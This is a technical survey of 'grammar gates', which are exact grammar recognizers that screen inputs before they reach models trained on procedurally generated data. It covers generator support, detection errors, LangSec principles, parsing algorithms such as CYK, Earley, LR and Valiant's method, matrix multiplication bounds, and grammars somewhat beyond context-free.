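# Exact grammar recognition as an input gate for models trained on procedurally generated data

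## What a grammar gate is and how to judge one

Procedurally generated training data comes from a computer program, called the generator, that makes random choices under fixed rules. Researchers use such data when they need to know exactly what a model has learned from, which is nearly impossible for a model trained on the open web. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a typical generator. The generator begins with a single start symbol and keeps replacing symbols until none can be replaced. Each replaceable symbol has three to five alternatives, each made of two or three symbols from the next layer down, and the generator picks one at random. Every run ends because replacements only lead downward.

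The developer of such a generator has a complete written description of the possible training inputs, which most model developers lack. A second program can use the same rules to check whether they could have produced a given string. A program that only answers yes or no is a recognizer, while one that also returns the structure of the strings it accepts is a parser. A grammar gate is a recognizer that checks inputs before they reach a model.

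The gate's recognizer reads the whole input string before the model receives any of it. Strings it accepts go to the model unchanged. If it rejects a string, the user gets a refusal and the model never runs. Without the gate, the user would get an answer either way, because a model returns output of the usual form even for an input unlike anything in its training data.

### Rules, derivations and a running example

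A grammar is a finite list of rules for rewriting symbols. Nonterminals are the symbols that the rules can rewrite, and terminals are the ones that make up finished strings. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, use a small grammar for arithmetic on a single number x. The whole of it fits in four lines:

```
S  → E
E  → E op E  |  f(E)  |  x
op → +  |  −  |  ×  |  /
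f  → sin  |  cos  |  exp  |  log  |  √
```

The vertical bar separates alternatives. The grammar is context-free, meaning each rule rewrites one symbol regardless of what surrounds it. In the original experiment, the model reads 1,000 pairs of numbers and writes an expression that fits them, so the expressions are outputs. To illustrate a gate, suppose instead that a model reads an expression and predicts the shape of its graph, and that all its training inputs came from this generator.

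A derivation is the sequence of rule applications that leads from the start symbol to a finished string. Here is one for x × sin(x + x), with the choice of operator or function folded into the step that introduces it:

| Step | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S becomes E | E |
| 2 | E becomes E op E, with × | E × E |
| 3 | left E becomes x | x × E |
| 4 | E becomes f(E), with sin | x × sin(E) |
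| 5 | E becomes E op E, with + | x × sin(E + E) |
| 6 | left E becomes x | x × sin(x + E) |
| 7 | E becomes x | x × sin(x + x) |

The parse tree records the same choices as a shape. It has × at the top, with x on the left branch and sin on the right. A + below sin joins two x's. The expression has three operators (×, sin and +), since functions count as operators.

The language of a grammar is the set of all strings of terminals that can be derived from the start symbol. Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, points out that generation and recognition involve the same set of strings but different work. A generator can apply any rule the grammar allows at each step, whereas a recognizer is given a string and must determine whether some sequence of rules produces it.

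### In the grammar, in the support

The rule that turns E into E op E applies to its own results, so the language of the four lines is infinite. Voigt and colleagues therefore stop at six operators per expression. Now take the sine of x seven times over:

```
sin(sin(sin(sin(sin(sin(sin(x)))))))
```

This string has a valid derivation in which S becomes E, E becomes sin(E) seven times, and the last E becomes x. A recognizer built from the four lines accepts it, but the generator never produces it because it has one operator too many.

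The support is the set of all inputs that the generator can produce with probability above zero. It can differ from the set of strings that the grammar rules allow, because it also depends on whatever the programmer put around those rules, so a gate has to account for the whole program accurately.

Even a simple cap can be ambiguous. The paper mostly describes it as a maximum number of operators, but in one place as a maximum tree depth. A sum of eight x's contains seven plus signs, yet a balanced tree for it is only three operators deep. Seven nested sines exceed the cap on either reading. The cap must be on the number of operators, because Voigt and colleagues enumerated every program under it, and even trees at most four operators deep number more than two trillion, too many for the dataset.

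Filters shrink the support further. The generator discards any expression that fails to give 1,000 distinct valid input-output pairs in a million attempts. The expression log(x − x) has only two operators, but it is the logarithm of zero for every x, so it never reaches the training data. The paper's supplement also describes a stricter filter that discards expressions invalid on more than 95% of test points. An expression that is valid on 1% of the interval would pass the first filter but fail this one, so a gate written from the main text alone would accept it.

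A count shows how much this matters. Let T(n) be the number of parse trees with exactly n operators. The top of a tree is either one of five functions over one smaller tree, or one of four arithmetic operators over two, so T(0) = 1 and

T(n) = 5 · T(n − 1) + 4 · Σ T(i) · T(n − 1 − i), with i running from 0 to n − 1.

Adding T(0) through T(6) gives 12,619,531 trees. Voigt and colleagues report a final collection of about 7 million. In their supplement, they write each tree with the operator before its arguments, so every tree has its own string. The rules and the cap together therefore still admit more than five million strings that the generator does not produce.

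Density is how probable each string in the support is, and so how often inputs like it appeared in training. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) samples its data from a probabilistic grammar, in which each alternative has a probability and these together define a distribution over the whole language. The probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities of its choices, and the probability of a string is the sum over its parse trees. Suppose a generator followed the arithmetic rules with equal chances at every choice and no cap on the number of operators. The string x would come up one time in three. The string x × sin(x + x) would come up one time in 58,320, because it needs six choices at one in three, two at one in four and one at one in five. Seven nested sines would come up about once in 513 million draws. All of these strings would be in the support, but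 a training set of a million strings would almost certainly not contain the last. A cap of six operators would reduce its probability to zero, which is the only kind of change in density that a membership test can detect.

Density can also change while the support stays the same. Voigt and colleagues drew different training sets of a million expressions from the same 7 million, in some cases favouring expressions far from their nearest neighbours, and the models' accuracy depended on which set they were trained on. A gate for that support would accept the same inputs for all these models, including the millions of expressions that any one training set left out.

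### Exactness and the two kinds of error

Let A be the set of strings a gate accepts and P the support of the generator, meaning the set of strings it can produce. A false accept is a string in A but not in P, and a false reject is a string in P but not in A. The gate is exact when A = P. For the arithmetic generator, four candidate gates compare as follows.

| Gate | False accepts | False rejects |
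|---|---|---|
| The four rules alone | infinitely many | none |
| The rules plus the six-operator cap | more than 5 million | none |
| Lookup in the full list of about 7 million expressions | none | none |
| Lookup in one training set of 1 million | none | about 6 million |

The lookup in the full list is exact, and it is possible because this support is finite and someone has already enumerated it. Most generators do not allow this. The lookup in the training set is a different policy, because it restricts the model to inputs it has already seen, which defeats the purpose of training one.

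*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) defines terms used in computer security for these properties. A sound parser accepts only strings in its language, a complete parser accepts every string in its language, and a terminating parser eventually halts on any string. Soundness rules out false accepts and completeness rules out false rejects, but only relative to the parser's own language. A parser for the four arithmetic rules can have all three properties and still make infinitely many false accepts as a gate. An exact gate therefore needs both a correct parser and a grammar whose language equals the support. The parser must also terminate, because a recognizer that runs forever on an input never accepts or rejects it.

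### Kinds of grammar

How hard it is to build an exact recognizer depends on what form the grammar's rules can take. The standard classification is the Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky began developing in the 1950s. It has four classes, and each includes all the languages of the class above it in the table (up to a technicality about the empty string).

| Class | What a rule may do | Machine that recognizes it | Example language |
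|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Rewrite one symbol, leaving at most one nonterminal, always at the same edge | Finite automaton (fixed memory) | Any number of a's, then any number of b's |
| Context-free | Rewrite one symbol into anything, whatever surrounds it | Pushdown automaton (adds a stack) | Correctly nested brackets |
| Context-sensitive | Depend on surrounding symbols, but never shorten the string | Linear bounded automaton (memory in proportion to the input) | Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order |
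| Unrestricted | Rewrite any group of symbols into any other | Turing machine (unlimited memory) | Descriptions of all programs that eventually halt |

*The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* distinguishes regular rules, which can extend a string only from its edge, from context-free rules, which can also expand it from the inside. The arithmetic rules expand strings from the inside, as step 5 of the derivation shows, and their language is context-free but not regular. The cap makes the language finite, and every finite language is regular. So a limit that looks like an implementation detail can move a generator's support into a simpler class than its rules suggest. Other details, such as requiring two distant parts of a string to match, can move it into a harder class.

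### Membership tests and statistical detectors

Most training data, such as photographs of cats, has no grammar that anyone can write down, so most work on refusing unfamiliar inputs uses out-of-distribution detectors instead. A detector computes a score s(x) for each input and compares it with a threshold τ. In the notation of *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), it outputs 1 to flag the input if s(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. The score may be the model's uncertainty about its answer, or the distance between the input's internal representation and those of the training inputs.

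The choice of threshold τ trades false rejects against false accepts. *Catalyst* (2026) follows the convention of setting τ so that 95% of in-distribution data passes, which means the detector rejects one legitimate input in twenty. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) explains why false accepts are harder to control. Developers can set a tolerable false-reject rate from training data alone, but to set the false-accept rate they would need a sample of the unfamiliar inputs, which they generally do not have in advance.

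"False positive" can mean opposite errors in different papers. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* counts a flagged input as a positive, so its false positives are legitimate inputs that the detector rejects. *Catalyst* reports false positives at the point where 95% of legitimate inputs pass, so its false positives are unfamiliar inputs that get through. Calling the first error a "false reject" and the second a "false accept" avoids the confusion.

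Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the scores often cannot track membership closely, which would make the threshold more than a minor nuisance. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by distance in the classifier's internal representation. The score ranked a dog as stranger than a picture from the trained classes 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The training task did not require the features that separate dogs from cats, so the classifier had not learned them. Models that estimate the probability of the input itself can also fail. Bomatter and colleagues recall a widely replicated result in which models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assign higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to pictures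 like those they were trained on.

A membership test has no score or threshold, and it does not use the model, so gaps in what the model learned cannot affect the result. However, it works only where the rules are available, and it checks only whether the generator could have produced an input, while detection concerns where the input actually came from. If a user types x × sin(x + x), the string came from a person, and users as a group may favour expressions that were rare in training. The gate accepts all of these expressions that lie in the support. A density-based score could in principle register that shift, so a developer might reasonably run one behind the gate.

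### Where the principle comes from

The rule of checking an input completely before acting on it comes from language-theoretic security, or LangSec, a school of computer security that formed in 2011. Its founders studied network software, which attackers break into by sending malformed messages. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues observed that every parser for a protocol is also a recognizer for it, and that programmers mostly write these recognizers by hand without specifying which language they should accept. They proposed defining the valid inputs as a formal language and checking whether each input belongs to it. LangSec's slogan for this approach is "Full Recognition Before Processing!", in contrast to the "shotgun parser", which scatters checks through code that already acts on the input.

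A LangSec handout describes the design in more detail. The developer starts from a formal description of the valid inputs. A recognizer rejects everything that does not conform and turns the rest into structured data, such as a tree, which is all the processing code works on. Work on the approach continues, and LangSec held its twelfth workshop in May 2026. Its members have also turned to AI, but to the outputs of models rather than their inputs. *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, by von Hippel and Miyazono, discusses parsing what language models produce and limiting the tools they can call.

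A grammar gate applies the slogan to a model's inputs. The approach fits unusually well in one way, because the generator's author has already largely written the precise grammar of expected inputs that is LangSec's hardest practical requirement. It fits less well in another way. The programmer of a network service writes the processing code by hand, on assumptions that the recognizer then enforces. A trained model instead learns its processing from examples, which may cover some parts of the support thickly and others hardly at all.

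## Theory of recognition cost for context-free generators

Every context-free grammar has a recognizer that always halts with the right answer. The proof uses Chomsky normal form, in which each rule replaces one nonterminal with either two nonterminals or a single token (one unit of the input, such as x, × or sin). A mechanical procedure converts any context-free grammar to this form without changing its language, apart from the empty string, which a recognizer can handle separately.

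A rule that produces two nonterminals makes the string one symbol longer, and a token rule leaves its length unchanged. Deriving a string of n tokens therefore takes exactly n − 1 rules of the first kind and n of the second, or 2n − 1 steps in all. A program can try every sequence of 2n − 1 rules and then stop. Without the normal form, this search might never end. Lee's *Fast Context-Free Grammar Parsing Requires Fast Boolean Matrix Multiplication* gives the example of the rules S → S and S → a, which allow infinitely many derivations of the string a. A program that tried all derivations in search of the string b would run forever.

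The arithmetic grammar looks like this in normal form:

```
E → E R  |  F P  |  x
R → O E
P → L Q
Q → E Z
O → +  |  −  |  ×  |  /
F → sin  |  cos  |  exp  |  log  |  √
L → (
Z → )
```

The old start symbol S disappears because its only rule rewrote it as E. R stands for an operator with its right-hand operand, and P for a bracketed argument. Of the 17 rules, five produce pairs of symbols and twelve produce single tokens. The string x − x × x has five tokens, so deriving it takes nine steps, and there are at most 17⁹ (about 119 billion) rule sequences to try. Because this number is finite, recognition is decidable, but a usable gate needs a faster method.

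### The CYK algorithm

John Cocke, Daniel Younger and Tadao Kasami independently found such a method in the 1960s. Their algorithm, CYK, works out which nonterminals can produce each substring, starting with the shortest substrings and storing every result. Abboud, Backurs and Vassilevska Williams (2015), in *If the Current Clique Algorithms are Optimal, so is Valiant's Parser*, describe it as filling a table D, in which the cell D(i, j) lists all nonterminals that can produce tokens i to j. Writing wᵢ for token i, the rules for filling the table are:

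- D(i, i) contains A if the grammar has the rule A → wᵢ.
- For i < j, D(i, j) contains A if the grammar has a rule A → B C and there is a split point k, with i ≤ k < j, such that B is in D(i, k) and C is in D(k + 1, j).

The recognizer accepts if D(1, n) contains the start symbol. For x − x × x, the finished table has 15 cells, with a dash for each empty one:

| Substring starts at | Ends at 1 | Ends at 2 | Ends at 3 | Ends at 4 | Ends at 5 |
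|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (x) | E | – | E | – | E |
| 2 (−) | | O | R | – | R |
| 3 (x) | | | E | – | E |
| 4 (×) | | | | O | R |
| 5 (x) | | | | | E |

The token rules fill the diagonal. At length two, the cell D(2, 3) gets R because − is an O, x is an E, and R → O E is a rule. D(1, 2) stays empty because no rule produces E followed by O. At length three, D(1, 3) gets E from the E in D(1, 1) and the R in D(2, 3), so x − x is an expression. The last cell, D(1, 5), gets E in two ways, either of which is enough for the recognizer to accept. Splitting after the first token gives x − (x × x), and splitting after the third gives (x − x) × x.

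In a string of n tokens, there are n − ℓ + 1 substrings of length ℓ, each with ℓ − 1 split points. The total number of split points over all lengths is (n³ − n)/6, which is 20 for five tokens and 166,666,500 for 1,000 tokens. The program checks every pair rule at each split point, so five pair rules require about 833 million checks for 1,000 tokens.

The number of rules can matter as much as the length of the string. Lee mentions a grammar for a subset of English with 22,773 rules. If all of them were pair rules, recognizing a 100-word sentence would take about 3.8 billion checks. Lee also points out that converting a grammar to normal form can square the number of rules.

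Recognizing the arithmetic generator's expressions takes relatively little computation because its six-operator cap limits them to 19 tokens, the length of six nested functions around one x. A 19-token string has 1,140 split points and requires 5,700 rule checks. The gate can enforce the cap by counting operators, since all parse trees of a string contain the same number. It can also reject any string over 19 tokens without parsing it, which causes no false rejects. A general-purpose gate without a length limit would be easy to attack, because a string of 100,000 tokens has about 167 trillion split points.

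### Earley's algorithm and LR parsing

CYK tests every split of every substring, including substrings that could not occur at that position in any valid string. Jay Earley's 1970 algorithm avoids much of this work by reading from left to right and keeping only partial matches that fit the tokens read so far. A partial match, called an item, consists of a rule, a mark showing how much of its right-hand side the parser has matched, and the position where the match began.

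At each position the parser performs three operations:

- Prediction adds the rules for every nonterminal that some item expects next.
- Scanning advances the items that expect the token that comes next in the input.
- Completion applies when an item has matched its whole rule. The parser goes back to the position where that item began and advances every item there that was waiting for its nonterminal.

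Earley's algorithm doesn't require the grammar to be in a normal form. It stores at most a constant times n items at each of the n positions, so there are on the order of n² items. If the grammar is ambiguous, the parser can reach the same item by completion through up to n different split points, so the worst-case time is cubic. If the grammar is unambiguous and has no useless rules, the parser can reach each item by completion in only one way, because a second way would give some string two parse trees. The time is then at most quadratic.

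LR parsing, which Donald Knuth introduced in 1965, takes linear time because it follows only one analysis. A parser generator first compiles the grammar into a table of actions. The parser then reads the input using a stack. At each step it either shifts, putting the next token on the stack, or reduces, replacing the right-hand side of a rule at the top of the stack with the nonterminal on the rule's left-hand side. This works only if the stack and a fixed number of upcoming tokens always determine the action. Grammars that meet this condition generate exactly the deterministic context-free languages.

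The original arithmetic rules fail this test. After x − x, with × as the next token, the parser could reduce x − x to an expression or shift the ×. These rules produce the same strings and pass it:

```
E → E op T  |  T
T → f(E)    |  x
```

An LR parser for arithmetic expressions accepts x − x × x after five shifts and eight reductions. It takes about 2,500 steps on a flat expression of about a thousand tokens, compared with 833 million checks for CYK. The parser groups operators from left to right, so its tree may differ from the generator's, but a yes-or-no gate uses only whether the parser accepts the input.

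A parser generator reports a conflict when given an unsuitable grammar, and developers should not ignore this warning. Many of these tools then shift by default, which is harmless for the original arithmetic rules but can change the language of other grammars. For example, the grammar S → a S a | ε generates all strings with an even number of a's. A parser that resolves every conflict by shifting accepts only the empty string, so a gate built on it would reject every other string the generator can produce. Parsing expression grammars, which try alternatives in a fixed order, also allow linear-time parsing but can change the language in a similar way.

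Some languages have an unambiguous grammar, but no LR parser can handle them. Even-length palindromes over two letters are one example, because a parser reading from the left cannot tell when it has reached the middle. Earley's algorithm takes at most quadratic time on them because their grammar is unambiguous.

### Typical generators and the cost of the model itself

Generators that build a tree and print it with its structure visible usually produce deterministic languages. A recognizer for the operator-first notation of Voigt and colleagues needs only one counter, which starts at 1 and holds the number of expressions still to come. An arithmetic operator adds 1, a function leaves the count unchanged, and an x subtracts 1. For × x sin + x x, the count after each token is 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 0. The recognizer accepts if the count first reaches zero at the last token. Abboud and colleagues note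 that a single pass also recognizes balanced brackets in linear time.

The layered generator in *Internal Planning in Language Models* is a harder case. It prints only the bottom layer of symbols, and since each replacement has two or three symbols, the string does not mark where one group ends and the next begins. The grammar may be ambiguous, and even if it is not, it may not be LR. A finite automaton for this language exists but could be far too large to build, so a developer should plan on CYK or Earley, perhaps with shortcuts. Six rounds of replacement give strings of 64 to 729 tokens, and the longest has about 65 million split points across all its substrings. But a symbol ℓ rounds above the bottom covers between 2^ℓ and 3^ℓ tokens, so the parser can skip shorter and longer substrings when it tests that symbol.

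A pass through a transformer takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, plus attention operations that grow with the square of the length. A small transformer with six layers of width 384 has about 10.6 million parameters. For 1,000 tokens, the parameters account for about 21 billion operations and attention for about 9 billion. CYK with five pair rules takes less than a thirtieth of that total. The two counts become equal at about 180 pair rules for 1,000 tokens, or at about 13,000 tokens with five rules.

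A parser and a transformer can perform the same number of operations but take different amounts of time. A graphics processor does the transformer's multiplications in large parallel batches, while a simple parser makes scattered memory lookups on one processor core. A general parser for a large grammar could well take longer than the model, but an LR parser would take no longer than the model at any input length.

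### Valiant's reduction to matrix multiplication

Leslie Valiant's 1975 method is still the fastest known in theory for general grammars. It uses a similarity between filling the CYK table and multiplying Boolean matrices, which contain only zeros and ones. The Boolean product of two matrices has a 1 in row i and column j if, for some k, the first matrix has a 1 at (i, k) and the second has a 1 at (k, j).

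Each nonterminal has its own Boolean matrix, with rows and columns for the gaps between tokens, including the two ends of the string. The matrix for B has a 1 at (i, k) if B can produce the tokens between gap i and gap k. For a rule A → B C, the Boolean product of the matrices for B and C has a 1 exactly where A can produce a substring through this rule. One multiplication therefore checks all the split points for that rule at once.

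The matrices are not known in advance, because the entries for long substrings depend on those for shorter ones. Valiant solved this problem by dividing the table into blocks recursively, so that the program multiplies blocks only after filling them in. The whole computation takes time on the order of g²·n^ω, where g is the size of the grammar and ω is the matrix multiplication exponent, the smallest number such that n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω operations.

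The schoolbook method gives ω ≤ 3, and Volker Strassen lowered the bound to 2.81 in 1969. Coppersmith and Winograd later reached 2.3755, and more than three decades of further work had only lowered it to 2.371177, according to *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026). In October 2026, OpenAI lowered the bound to 9/4, or 2.25, in *An Upper Bound of 9/4 for the Matrix Multiplication Exponent*, the last of three preprints.

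OpenAI's proof concerned exact arithmetic on complex numbers and did not construct an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm that uses only integers and takes O(n^(9/4+γ)) operations for any γ > 0. A parser needs integer arithmetic because the ordinary product of two zero-one matrices counts the matching values of k, and the Boolean product has a 1 wherever that count is positive. General context-free recognition therefore now has an upper bound of about n^2.25.

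For 1,000 tokens, n³ is a billion and n^2.25 is under six million, but these figures leave out the constant factors. Pass calls the n^2.25 algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. Even Strassen's much simpler method is faster than ordinary matrix multiplication only for matrices with more than 100 rows, according to Lee. Abboud and colleagues add that ordinary parsers often beat Valiant's algorithm in practice, even when it uses Strassen's method. A developer building a gate therefore has no reason to use the n^2.25 algorithm.

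### Why the 9/4 lower bound does not bind a parser

OpenAI proved in *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, dated November 24, 2026, that the exponent cannot be lower than 9/4. According to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц*, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. This bound does not imply that Valiant's parser is optimal.

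Valiant's reduction shows that a fast algorithm for matrix multiplication gives a fast algorithm for context-free recognition. It does not establish a lower bound on recognition time, because some other method might be faster still.

The lower bound also applies to a different kind of computation from parsing. According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, it covers formal arithmetic circuits, which treat the matrix entries as variables and must compute every entry of the product exactly, using only the four arithmetic operations. A parser's matrix entries are known zeros and ones, so a program can branch on them, pack many into one machine word or look up precomputed results.

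Known lower bounds for such unrestricted Boolean computation are far weaker. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes one that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed in the same preprint. Under this bound, a Boolean circuit needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a, to check a list for duplicates. Complexity theorists had sought a bound of this kind since the early 1970s, but it is only a factor of (log n)^a above linear.

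Even a Boolean version of the 9/4 bound would tell us little about recognition, because a string of n tokens holds too little information. Abboud and colleagues describe a 1970s reduction by Harrison and Havel in which a recognizer verifies the product of two matrices with only √n rows each. An exponent of 9/4 on matrices of that size gives only n^1.125. Verifying a product might also be easier than computing it. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (2026) rules this out for deterministic computation with real numbers, but leaves the general question open for number systems of fixed positive characteristic, such as arithmetic modulo 2.

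### Lee's reduction

A convincing lower bound for parsing needs a reduction that turns a problem believed to be hard into a parsing problem. Lee's 2002 reduction converts any parser that runs in time O(g·n^(3−ε)) into an algorithm that multiplies m × m Boolean matrices in time O(m^(3−ε/3)).

The construction encodes the matrices in the grammar. The string depends only on m and consists of 3d + 6 distinct tokens, where d is the cube root of m rounded up. Lee divides each row or column number by d and keeps the quotient and the remainder. A 1 at row i and column k of the first matrix becomes a rule for a nonterminal labelled with the quotients of i and k, and the rule produces a stretch of the string whose ends depend on their remainders. A 1 at row k and column j of the second matrix gives a similar rule, whose stretch starts immediately after a first-matrix stretch if the remainders of k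 match. Further rules join two nonterminals only if their quotients for k agree. Two stretches can therefore combine only when both the quotient and the remainder of k match, which is the condition for a 1 in the product.

In Lee's result, for matrices with 1,000 rows, the string has 36 tokens and the grammar can have about three million rules. A grammar gate instead has a small fixed grammar and strings that may be long. Abboud and colleagues calculate that Lee's result implies cubic time only if the grammar's size is at least on the order of n⁶. The result also applies only to parsers that report which nonterminals cover which substrings, so it does not cover a recognizer that returns only yes or no.

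The new exponent weakens Lee's result further. The grammar has size g on the order of m² and the string has length n on the order of m^(1/3), so a parser that ran in time g·n would multiply m × m matrices in time m^(7/3), or about m^2.33. That would have beaten the record exponent of 2.371 that stood until October 2026, but it would be slower than the algorithm known now. Lee's reduction is therefore no longer evidence even against a linear-time general parser.

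Combinatorial methods avoid the algebraic cancellation behind Strassen's algorithm and its successors. The term has no precise definition, but it covers nearly all parsers in practical use. The combinatorial matrix multiplication hypothesis holds that no such method multiplies n × n matrices in time n^(3−ε) for any fixed ε above zero, which counts against combinatorial parsers that improve on cubic time by a fixed power of n. *Combinatorial Boolean Matrix Multiplication in n^3/2^{Ω(√log n)} Time* (Cui, Liu and Woodruff, 2026) gives the fastest combinatorial algorithm so far, and known reductions extend the gain to context-free parsing. The saving grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, so it does not refute the hypothesis. It also has no practical effect, since the paper's parameter choices apply only when n is on the order of 2^1280.

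### The clique bound and its collapse

Abboud and colleagues wanted a lower bound for algorithms that use a single fixed grammar and only answer yes or no. They used the k-Clique problem, which asks whether a network of n nodes contains k nodes that are all connected to one another. The best algorithm known at the time ran in n^(ωk/3) time, and under the k-Clique hypothesis, no algorithm could be substantially faster.

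The reduction searches for a clique of 3k nodes by listing all cliques of k nodes and writing each into a long string as a coded block. The grammar is the same for every network. It accepts the string if and only if the string contains three blocks such that every node in each is connected to every node in the other two, which means the three blocks form a clique of 3k nodes. Abboud and colleagues proved that if a recognizer for this grammar takes time T(n), then k-Clique takes time on the order of T(n^(k/3+1)). The extra 1 is negligible for large k, so a recognizer with an exponent below ω would give a clique algorithm faster than n^(ωk/3). Valiant's parser is therefore optimal under the hypothesis. A combinatorial version of the hypothesis, with 3 in place of ω, implies that CYK and Earley are optimal among combinatorial parsers.

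The fall of ω to 9/4 did not affect this argument, because it sped up Valiant's parser and the clique algorithm equally. But several related hypotheses were refuted that autumn. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, found a faster algorithm for cliques of four nodes in networks whose links each join three nodes. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, extended the refutation to links that join any fixed number of nodes from three up. Neither result covers ordinary networks, on which the parsing bound depends. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who had proved that bound with two others, then refuted the hypothesis for ordinary networks with Or Zamir in *The k-clique hypothesis is dead, for good* (November 2026). Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires N^2 Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, cites their paper and declares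 that the lower bounds based on the clique hypothesis are void for a related problem about stack machines.

The following table shows where this leaves the lower bounds on recognition.

| Assumption | Least time it implies | Applies to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Clique hypothesis | about n^ω | One fixed grammar, any method | Refuted |
| Combinatorial k-Clique hypothesis | about n³ | One fixed grammar, combinatorial methods | Unclear |
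| Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | about n² | Recognition by any method | Refuted |
| Combinatorial matrix multiplication hypothesis | about n^1.5 | Recognition by combinatorial methods | Open |
| None | about n²/log n | Online recognition | Proved |

Majumdar refers simply to "the clique hypothesis" and does not treat the combinatorial version separately. If the new clique algorithm relies on algebraic cancellation, it does not refute the combinatorial version; otherwise it refutes both. The combinatorial matrix multiplication hypothesis still stands, but that does not settle the matter, because it corresponds to cliques of three nodes and the parsing bound needs large ones. Until this is clear, n^1.5, which comes from Harrison and Havel's reduction, is the safer figure for combinatorial recognition with a fixed grammar.

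Abboud and colleagues mentioned the quadratic bound in the third row in passing, as a fallback. It assumed that checking whether a logical formula with n variables is satisfiable takes close to 2^n steps, even when each clause is limited to k terms, for large enough k. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic that need only 2^(o(n)) steps for every fixed k, which refutes the assumption. They note that a related hypothesis, with no limit on clause length, remains open. That hypothesis might still imply a quadratic bound.

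The bound in the last row is unconditional, but it applies to Turing machines that must output, after each token and before reading the next, whether the string so far is valid. A gate does not have to do this. Majumdar's own quadratic bound is also unconditional, but it measures time against the size of the stack machine, whereas a gate's grammar stays fixed while its inputs vary in length.

None of the refutations provides a faster parser. The reduction turns fast parsers into fast clique algorithms but not the reverse, so Valiant's method, which now runs in about n^2.25 time, remains the fastest known for general grammars.

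## Theory of decidability for context-sensitive generators and generator programs

Many generators enforce rules that no context-free grammar can express. *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* (Crump, Turcotte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CSV files, which store a table as text with one record per line. A context-free grammar can describe lines made of fields and separators, but it cannot require every line to have the same number of fields. Programming languages have a similar rule that a program must declare a variable before using it. Two simpler cases are strings of a's, then b's, then c's, in equal numbers, and strings made of some text followed by an exact copy.

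A context-free recognizer is limited by its stack, which is its only unbounded memory. To compare the number of a's and b's, it adds a mark to the stack for each a and removes one for each b. If the numbers match, the stack is then empty, and nothing remains to compare with the c's. The recognizer also can't check for copied text, because a stack returns symbols in reverse order. It can check that an arbitrary string is followed by its reverse, as in abccba, but not by a copy of itself, as in abcabc.

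Declared variables are a problem mainly when names can have any length. If a simple language has only 26 one-letter names and no nested blocks, a finite automaton can remember which names the program has declared, but it needs a state for each of the 2²⁶ (about 67 million) possible sets of names.

### Grammars slightly beyond context-free

Linguists developed several kinds of grammar for such patterns because some human languages contain them. *Parsing Linear Context-Free Rewriting Systems with Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen and Gildea, 2015) discusses Swiss German, whose word order corresponds to strings of m a's, n b's, m c's and n d's. The same pattern occurs in a program that defines two functions, with m and n parameters, and later calls them in the same order.

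Their grammar for this language works with pairs of strings. In slightly simplified notation, with ε for the empty string, the rules are:

```
B = (ε, ε)
B = (b x, d y)   if B = (x, y)
A = (x, y)       if B = (x, y)
A = (a x, c y)   if A = (x, y)
S = x y          if A = (x, y)
```

The pair starts as (ε, ε) and becomes (b, d), then (ab, cd), then (aab, ccd), and the last rule joins the two parts into aabccd. The string has as many a's as c's and as many b's as d's because every step adds to both parts at once. A rule that turns (x, y) into (a x b, c y) gives equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. Rules that add the same letter to the end of both parts produce copied text.

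A nonterminal's fan-out is the number of separate parts of a string that it can cover. Context-free grammars have fan-out one. Tree-adjoining grammars, which Bringmann and Wellnitz (2018) define in *Clique-Based Lower Bounds for Parsing Tree-Adjoining Grammars*, have fan-out two. A tree-adjoining grammar starts from a small tree and repeatedly inserts other trees at marked nodes inside it. An inserted tree can add text on both sides of the text that was already below the node, so its own text ends up in two places.

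A table-filling recognizer like CYK also works for these grammars, but each cell describes two substrings instead of one. The typical rule combines the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂) into (x₁y₁, y₂x₂). The recognizer must try every combination of six positions: the start and end of the whole span, the two points where an x meets a y, and the two edges of the gap in the middle. Recognition therefore takes O(n⁶) time. For 100 tokens, a single rule has about 1.7 billion possible arrangements, compared with 166,650 for a context-free rule.

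The same reasoning applies to grammars with higher fan-out, known as multiple context-free grammars or linear context-free rewriting systems. If the fan-out is f and each rule combines at most two nonterminals, there are up to 3f positions to try, so recognition takes O(n^(3f)) time. This is polynomial for any fixed grammar, but the degree depends on the grammar. Cohen and Gildea note that recognition is NP-hard if f is unbounded.

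Fast matrix multiplication lowers the running time for tree-adjoining grammars to O(n^(2ω)), or about n^4.5 with the October 2026 exponent of 9/4. Large constant factors make this impractical, as they do for context-free parsing. Bringmann and Wellnitz also proved a matching lower bound, assuming the k-Clique hypothesis for ordinary graphs. Abboud and colleagues' bound for context-free parsing relies on the same hypothesis.

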